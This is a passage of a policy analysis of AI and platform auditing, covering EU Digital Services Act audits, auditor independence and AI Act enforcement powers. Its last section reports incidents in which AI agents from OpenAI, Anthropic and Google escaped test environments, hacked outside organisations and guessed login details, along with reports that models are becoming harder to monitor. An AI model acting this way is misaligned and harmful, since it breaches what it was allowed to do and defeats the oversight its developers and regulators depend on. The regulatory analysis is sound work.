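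*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a similar case at Twitter, where outside researchers and the company's own staff confirmed that its software for cropping pictures was more likely to highlight white faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most image previews.

These audits tested well-known products, found large gaps and attracted press attention. *Gender Shades* also compared named competitors, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. A routine annual audit of a little-known hiring tool is unlikely to have the same effect, especially if applicants can't find the results.

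### Earlier assessment, monitoring and incident reports

Audits after deployment are one of several ways to find harms, and each of the others makes up for some of their weaknesses.

| Check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | The provider can fix the system before it affects anyone | Real users and uses may differ from those in the test |
| Audit after deployment | The auditor can examine real decisions | The finding may come late and soon go out of date |
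| Continuous monitoring | It can reveal a change within days | It covers only what somebody chose to measure |
| Incident reports | They can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for | Somebody has to notice the harm and report it |

*Can AI be Auditable?* argues that auditing a system before deployment is far more effective than fixing problems afterwards. This is plausible for harms that a provider can foresee, such as the cropping software's preference for white faces, which a test on a few thousand pictures could have revealed. The claim is much less convincing for harms that depend on how millions of people use a system. An assessment before release also gives the public little protection if the provider does it alone and can ignore the result.

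Older industries rarely rely on one check. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of new medicines only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation combines approval of designs with mandatory incident reports, and near misses often give warning of later accidents. These checks did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Brundage and colleagues attribute partly to letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

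Incident reports can also help auditors choose what to measure. Brundage and colleagues compared their proposed list of risks with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every serious incident involving the kind of general-purpose system that concerned them. But the database contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so a harm that leaves no visible trace could be missing from both the database and the list.

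Suppose a vendor updates its hiring software in March, and the new version recommends applicants over fifty half as often. The vendor could have caught this before release by testing the update on old applications. An employer that monitored selection rates every week would probably notice by April, while an audit in December would come after nine months of unfair rejections. Incident reports probably wouldn't help, because rejected applicants can't see how the software ranked anyone else.

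## Who audits the companies, and who checks the auditors

Even an auditor with full access and plenty of data may be lenient with the company that pays it. This is a particular concern under the EU's Digital Services Act, because the largest platforms and search engines hire and pay their own auditors. These companies published the first audits in 2024 and are now publishing the third round. The reports are a good test of whether private auditors could do much of the checking that public authorities lack the staff to do.

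### A yearly audit, step by step

Article 37 of the Act requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audit must cover all the duties in one chapter of the Act, such as handling complaints, explaining recommendations and protecting children, plus any codes of conduct the platform has signed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out most of the details.

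1. The platform chooses an auditor, checks that it is independent and competent, and signs a contract, which becomes an annex to the audit report.
2. Before the auditor starts, the platform describes its internal controls and the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to data, systems, staff and premises.
3. The auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied, and "negative" that it did not. "Positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about its benchmarks.
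4. The auditor combines these conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
5. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has one month to answer in an "audit implementation report". It can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and explains what it will do instead.
6. The platform sends both reports to the authorities and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It may black out confidential passages.

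The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for each conclusion, which means high but not absolute confidence.

### The rules on independence

An auditor must not have sold services related to the audited matters to the platform in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The European Commission interprets "services" broadly, so staff training, software development or even a one-off test of the platform's content moderation can disqualify a firm. Auditing the company's accounts does not. The platform must not influence the auditor's methods, samples or conclusions.

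These rules are stricter than New York City's, but the platform itself checks whether its auditor meets them. The Act has no register of approved auditors, and no public body routinely inspects their work. A platform can also replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

### The first round

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

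KPMG counted negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services, but one failed duty is enough for a negative opinion. Its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that auditors reached a negative conclusion on only 11% of individual duties and a fully positive one on 72%.

The count of 18 is uncertain, because a chart in the same analysis shows 84% negative opinions for that year, which is 16 of 19. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the same reports and lists eight services with at least one "not compliant" finding. Another ten had at least one "partly compliant" finding, and only Wikipedia had neither. KPMG's 18 included "qualified" opinions, in which an auditor finds that a company complied except on certain points, so it probably matches Zornetta's eight plus ten. The number of faults varied widely between services. Google Maps was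 partly compliant on four of the 74 duties its auditor assessed, while Booking.com failed 17 of 80 and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on another 30.

The audits caught errors that readers of the platforms' public reports could not have found. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's internal data and got different figures from those Zalando had published. At Booking.com, it found wrong totals for the orders that governments had sent about illegal or unsafe products. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems behind its transparency report, so Deloitte could not check the figures. These cases support Zornetta's conclusion that a legal duty to disclose does not make the disclosures reliable.

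### What the auditors left out

Auditors did less well on duties that require judgement. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, an article for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, Holznagel found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG left out six of TikTok's duties for the same reason. These included the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections.

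EY said the investigations might produce important evidence it had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had recommended this approach in many such cases. Auditors also worry about legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The Commission's rules give them some support, since an auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

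Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate, and I find his argument stronger. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The opposing argument could excuse an auditor from almost any difficult question, because someone else might always have evidence the auditor lacks. Leaving duties under investigation unaudited also removes the second opinion where it is most needed.

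The auditors also mostly avoided interpreting the law. EY copied the text of the Act into its report as the audit criteria and added Facebook's definitions of vague terms where they existed. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, but found no place where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give legal interpretations.

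*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, covering three rules: users must be able to control recommendations, platforms must not profile minors for advertising, and advertisers must not target people by sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation.

The auditors tested these rules differently. The ban on profiling minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a definition based on the age users gave. For YouTube, EY reported that the system classified adults and minors with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure. KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more open about its limits. It said it could not tell whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, because it lacked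 evidence on all the changes to the system.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach negative conclusions, while those who made vague claims of success tended to reach positive ones. The pattern is worrying, but it comes from four reports by two firms. The researchers also saw only the public versions, so the auditors may have done more than those versions describe.

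The auditors also declined to judge the algorithms themselves. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, and the KPMG report on TikTok and the Deloitte report on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommendations, and checked that the main parameters matched the public description. Such a check can show whether the description is accurate, but not whether the recommendations spread misinformation.

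### X changes its auditor

FTI did not follow the industry's advice. It assessed X's duties on systemic risk even though the Commission had been investigating them since December 2023, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on them. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes what it found:

- X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks.
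- X said it had a separate assessment of its data practices but did not produce it.
- X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI wanted it to consider the risks that the policy might create.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

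X's concern about conflicting instructions was reasonable, but it hardly explains why X could not produce a document it claimed to have. X could also have fixed many of the gaps without waiting for the Commission. Changing auditors was legal, and no public evidence proves that X did it to get a milder report. But the industry group's advice was public, so X could predict that BDO would probably stay silent on the most awkward questions.

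The case does not prove that every platform shops for a lenient auditor, since only two of the 19 services in the first round, X and AliExpress, had changed auditors by the second. AliExpress apparently moved from KPMG to FTI. But keeping the same auditor is not strong evidence of independence either, because platforms have little need to switch if their auditor is already cautious.

### The second and third rounds

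The second round, from November 2025, looked slightly better. KPMG examined 23 reports and found 19 negative overall opinions. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. The share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%.

KPMG calls this steady improvement. Some of the improvement may well be real, because platforms had more time to write procedures and keep records. But the percentages exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, so a platform's share of negative conclusions can also fall when an auditor declines to judge. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

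X's audits show how hard the results are to interpret. Zornetta recorded nine "not compliant" findings in FTI's audit, but BDO's audit contained no negative conclusion on any duty. The Commission's formula requires at least one such conclusion for a negative overall opinion, but BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion, citing the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion, for much the same reason.

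Wikipedia had the only clean report in the first round and the highest share of negative conclusions in the second, apparently with the same auditor. Part of the change may be an artefact, because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article. Still, the scores don't show whether Wikipedia got worse or the auditor became stricter.

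Results also got worse for some duties. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell that person its decision and how to challenge it. Auditors reached negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the second-round reports, up from 15%.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents available on 1 December 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. Most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would endanger adults' privacy and push users to less safe sites. FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

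According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors in this round must now also check whether platforms that signed the code of conduct on disinformation keep their commitments.

### Could private auditors replace public staff?

The case for relying on private auditors assumes that they are skilled and independent enough, that they have an agreed standard to audit against, and that the regulator uses their findings.

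Accounting firms have some of the skills needed. They can trace a published figure back to a company's records, as Deloitte did at Zalando. They have shown much less skill at judging recommendation systems, although the rules let them hire outside experts for this. Tough auditors can also be wrong. FTI concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, but the Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary findings.

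Independence is harder to assess because outsiders see the report but not the discussions behind it. The fee rules stop a platform from paying more for a good result, but they don't remove the auditor's wish to keep the client. EY audited five Google services in the first round, so it had five contracts to lose if Google went elsewhere. FTI's repeated findings against Pornhub show that a paid auditor can be strict, but a strict auditor offers little protection if clients are free to replace it.

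The lack of an agreed standard is probably the most serious problem, and the law partly causes it. The European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor wants to criticise, the auditor should give a conclusion of "positive with comments". Zornetta quotes a critic who compares this to companies supplying the "answer key" for their own homework. Holznagel reads the rule more narrowly. He thinks platforms may supply the measurements, but the auditor still has to decide what the Act requires.

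Auditors' complaints about the rules are fair. Large audit firms warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and might undermine independence. KPMG adds that the final audit rules appeared after the first audit period had begun, and that platforms could decide what terms such as "user friendly" meant. Few platforms had ever set up such extensive controls, let alone had them audited. These problems explain much of the caution in the first round, but not why auditors gave no opinion on duties just because the Commission was investigating.

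The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors suggest a solution. Once the Commission had described what it expected, platforms started to measure themselves against the text, and an auditor can now point to a specific passage that a platform has ignored. Good private audits therefore depend on public staff who understand the subject well enough to write such guidelines.

There is limited evidence that regulators use audit findings. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national authorities searched the first risk assessments and audits for the most common risks. But most visible enforcement starts from something other than audits. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission, 15 of which led to investigations. It is unclear whether audit findings prompted any of those requests, or whether FTI's criticisms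 contributed to the case against X.

AliExpress is the clearest example of an audit leaving work to public staff. In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no opinion on whether the marketplace properly assessed and reduced its risks, because the Commission was investigating. The Commission's staff completed the investigation and found major faults. According to findings quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly, and sellers could easily avoid checks by listing a product in the wrong category. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million and told it to submit a plan to correct the faults.

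So far, private auditors have been a useful addition to public staff but a poor replacement for them. They save officials some work on records and published figures, but officials still have to investigate the most important questions themselves, such as whether a platform's recommendations cause harm and whether the platform has done enough about it.

### Other ways to choose, pay and check auditors

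Other regimes give the company less control over who audits it, or have somebody inspect the auditor.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The platform | No one routinely |
| Skilled person under the UK's Online Safety Act | The regulator, or the company with its approval | The company | The regulator |
| Notified body under the AI Act | The provider, from a list of approved bodies | The provider | A national authority |
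| Assigned auditor paid from a pool | The regulator, at random | A central fund | Inspectors who repeat some tests |
| Audit of a listed US company's accounts | The company's audit committee | The company | A public oversight board |
| Civil-society audit | The group that does it | Donors and research funders | Other researchers and the company |

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a report by a "skilled person" on a question such as whether a platform's age checks work. Ofcom either appoints the expert itself or has the company appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in both cases. UK financial regulators have had a similar power for more than two decades. This arrangement greatly reduces the expert's incentive to please the company, because the regulator sets the question and decides whom to appoint or approve next time.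 But the regulator orders a report only where it already suspects a problem or wants to understand a risk, while a yearly audit covers every large platform.

Notified bodies are closer to the Digital Services Act's model. A provider can choose and pay its notified body, but a national authority must first approve the body and then monitor it. Among the listed high-risk uses, mainly biometric systems may need a notified body. Providers of systems for most other listed uses, such as hiring software, can assess their own products.

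The AI Act's system has no real record yet, but an auditor in a similar system for medical devices missed a fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's newer rules on medical devices require unannounced visits. Approving an auditor in advance is therefore not enough if its duties don't include looking for fraud.

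The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in which one group of factories continued to hire their own auditors. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of the auditors' measurements repeated. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

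Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that incentives matter, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment or of the pool. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than checking whether a platform has reduced a risk to elections. A pool would be easier to justify for AI audits that use a clear measure, such as impact ratios in hiring, because a second auditor could repeat the calculation.

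After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. Hardly anyone would have known about these failures without the inspections. The figure exaggerates how common they are, because the board selects many of the audits for looking risky.

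Albert notes that Britain's audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. The case had nothing to do with X, but it shows that reputation and professional rules are not enough to keep a large firm honest. No comparable body checks the evidence behind Digital Services Act audits. The Commission could start by asking auditors for their working papers on a few audits each year.

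Outside groups can raise problems that paid auditors leave out. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Non-profits complained that Facebook and Instagram offered this option but did not remember the user's choice. Holznagel points out that EY did not mention the problem. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the choice last for Dutch users.

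Audits by civil-society groups cannot replace the official ones, because the groups rarely see internal data and study only the issues they have money and people for. Companies also do not have to follow the groups' recommendations. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, published recommendations after the first round of platforms' risk reports, but found no meaningful change in how the second round dealt with threats to elections and public debate. The role of such groups may grow, however. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that the Commission's review of the Act, for which it opened a call for evidence on 4 December, will also consider what part outside groups should play in enforcement.

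### Auditing the developers of frontier AI

Proposals to audit the companies that build the most advanced AI models face the same problems. Few laws require the deeper outside audits that Brundage and colleagues want. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

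Another Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The designating authority would have needed enough expertise to notice if one organisation approved almost everybody.

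The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. It allows exceptions, such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. These evaluations test a model, while an audit could also check whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one client could ruin a specialist auditor. The case for a pool, or for auditors appointed by a regulator, is therefore stronger here than for audits of hiring software, which has thousands of users. But few people outside these companies have the skills to audit them, and strict rules against past business ties would exclude some of the best candidates. A sensible compromise would be to let auditors recruit former employees of AI companies but bar those recruits from auditing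 their old employers for a few years.

OpenAI, a leading developer, will soon face a compulsory audit under existing law. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts four months after the designation, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. OpenAI could publish the report as late as March 2028. It will choose and pay the auditor, and the audit will cover its duties under the Digital Services Act, which do not include a general check of how it tests new models before release.

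## The legal powers an enforcer needs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's first audit under the Digital Services Act is unlikely to examine how that happened, and the company may not publish the report until 2028. An authority needs its own legal powers to get answers sooner or to stop a dangerous practice.

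### From a complaint to a fine

An authority can receive complaints, demand documents, test the system, inspect the company, order a correction, take the product off the market and impose a fine. These powers are listed roughly from least to most intrusive for the company. The first four help the authority find out what happened, and the last three let it act on what it found.

A complaint gives the authority a reason to look at a company, but it rarely proves a violation. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes how New York's financial regulator investigated customers' complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. For each complainant, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debts and missed payments. A statistical analysis of the lending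 policy found no unlawful discrimination. The customers could not have discovered this themselves because they saw only their own credit decisions.

Documents can show what a company knew. A rejected applicant may suspect that ranking software marks down older people, and the vendor's test results may show that its engineers noticed the problem a year ago. But an authority cannot obtain records that don't exist. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over alleged racial discrimination in its prices, it had no data on its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the customers the settlement might cover.

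A test can show whether the system behaves as the documents describe. For example, an official could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, including kinds of application the vendor never tried. The vendor could still give the official a cleaned-up version of the software. An inspection helps with this because officials can see which version an employer runs, question staff and look for records the company left out. French officials caught the breast-implant maker PIP this way.

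Once the authority knows what is wrong, it can order a correction. In 2022, the US Department of Justice settled a case alleging that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex. Meta had to build a system to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, but this surely mattered less to a company of Meta's size than the correction did.

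Withdrawing a system is useful when nobody knows how to correct the fault, or when people would be harmed while it was being corrected. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters. The system once produced more than 900 alerts in five days from a single stored image. A fine can punish a violation that has already ended, but it does not protect people from a system still in use.

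An authority benefits from having a full range of enforcement powers. If it can only send warning letters or ban a product, it will probably send letters, because a ban is hard to justify for all but the most serious violations.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the European Commission most of these powers over general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them. National market surveillance authorities have somewhat different powers over most other AI systems.

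| Power | General-purpose models | Most other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | From the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model | From anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation |
| Demand documents | Article 91 | Documentation and data sets |
| Test | Article 92, up to full access to the model | Yes, with source code as a last resort |
| Inspect premises | No express power | Yes, without notice if necessary |
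| Order correction | Article 93 | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Article 93 | Yes |
| Fine | Article 101, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Under national law, with the same ceiling for most violations |

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to judge whether the provider complies. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or the Office is investigating a systemic risk.

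Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Most outside evaluators of the leading models get far less access.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to tailor the model's answers to the test. If the Commission lacks the skills for an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts, after checking for ties such as contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

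Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries. The Commission can also require measures against a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may therefore have to complete a technical evaluation before it can order a specific safeguard for the most dangerous models. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can shorten the process by making them binding.

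The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall should work well for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, because the provider can switch it off, but would work badly for a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

Article 101 allows fines for violating the Act, and for refusing to give information or access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring an order. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

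The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model without opening formal proceedings, but it must open proceedings before it can fine a provider. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. Outside emergencies, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, let it see the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The implementing rules took effect on 10 August 2026 and give the Commission five years after a violation to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

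The lack of a power to inspect premises may matter less than it seems, because several of the leading providers have their headquarters and most of their engineers in the United States, where EU officials cannot simply search an office. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials can question company staff. But if an employee's account contradicts a document, the Office may have no way to look through the company's other records without asking the company for them.

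### National authorities

National authorities use powers that the EU designed for products such as toys and electrical goods. They can enter business premises, buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. The AI Act adds access to the data a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements and its other checks have proved insufficient.

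Authorities enforcing the EU AI Act can also find out who is covered more easily than New York City's enforcers can. If a vendor sells software for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, but decides that its product poses no significant risk, it must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The authority can then request the reasoning and challenge it. In New York, an employer that reaches a similar conclusion does not have to disclose it. The EU procedure does not catch a vendor that ignores it entirely, but an authority that finds an unregistered system can start with the failure to register.

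The EU shortened the registration form in July 2026 but kept the duty to register. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office and postponed most duties for high-risk systems.

### Which systems moved to the AI Office

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, makes the Office solely responsible for these systems. It extends that responsibility to cases where another company in the same group developed the model, and to AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model.

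National or specialised authorities remain responsible for several exceptions: AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure and the justice system, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

A few examples show how the division works:

- OpenAI built ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office supervises it. It would do so anyway because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine.
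- If a start-up builds ranking software on a model from OpenAI, a national authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model.
- If OpenAI sold ranking software built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. A national authority would still supervise an outside employer that used the software.

The main argument for centralising these powers is that a problem in a chatbot often starts in the model. One office can examine both, and a provider does not have to explain the same system to 27 authorities. The Omnibus gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including on-site inspections. The Office can inspect a company's premises when investigating its chatbot, even though the articles on general-purpose models do not provide for on-site inspections.

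The drawback is that a national authority cannot act alone if the AI Office is slow. An authority with good reason to suspect a violation can ask the Office to assess the case. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't. It has no similar deadline for finishing the case.

The Omnibus's preamble also says that officials can use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. An official who learns from ChatGPT's platform audit that a safeguard has failed may have to request the same evidence again under the AI Act. This protects companies from penalties under one law based on answers they gave under the other, but it reduces the benefit of having one institution enforce both laws.

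Two smaller changes help with problems that appeared in other regimes. First, the AI Office can recover its full costs from a company that has broken the rules on these systems. Second, if a system needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf. The provider still pays, but it can no longer pick whichever assessor it prefers, and the Commission can remove an assessor that does poor work.

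### Which duties the EU postponed

Powers are of little use until there is a duty to enforce. The main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, good data and human oversight, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses | Hiring, education, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
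| Regulated products and their safety components | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators said they delayed the duties because many member states had not set up their authorities and the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Without the delay, companies would have been judged against unfinished standards, often with no authority in place to judge them. But the delay also rewards governments for missing their deadlines. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU cannot rely on these duties when ranking software treats her unfairly, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

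A vendor that has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling it after that date without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch products in autumn 2027 and to describe later updates as minor. National authorities will have to decide when an update changes the design significantly.

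### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the EU authorities, reports that the letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Until then, the Office had taken a very cooperative approach. It now expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply.

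Copyright was one of the two main subjects of the requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Office therefore treated a failure to publish or reply as a reason to send a request, which an authority can do when it already knows who the providers are. The number of published summaries roughly doubled between August and December. The requests may have contributed, although some providers would probably have published anyway.

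The Office sent the other questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Office had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

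The word "simple" matters because EU law often distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform for a false answer to a simple request, but not for failing to reply. If the Commission repeats the questions in a formal decision, the platform has to answer and can challenge the decision in court. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which a provider that ignores the first request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

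The AI Act itself is stricter on providers. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information and does not distinguish between simple and other requests. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) also reports that refusing a request can by itself lead to a fine. The Commission seems to prefer two steps, but a provider that ignored the first request would risk a fine.

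### OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents

The Hugging Face incident happened shortly before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Two OpenAI models powered the agent. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

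The Commission's public warnings sharpened as the incidents accumulated. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

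Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission's AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more information. One subject of the requests was whether providers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

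The Commission then asked for more details in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

That first question suggests that the Office still depends heavily on what the companies tell it. It knew about incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, but it could not be sure there were no others. The Commission's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that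 the experts feared many incidents were going unreported. The whistleblower channel could help, since an engineer may know about an escape that the company has not disclosed.

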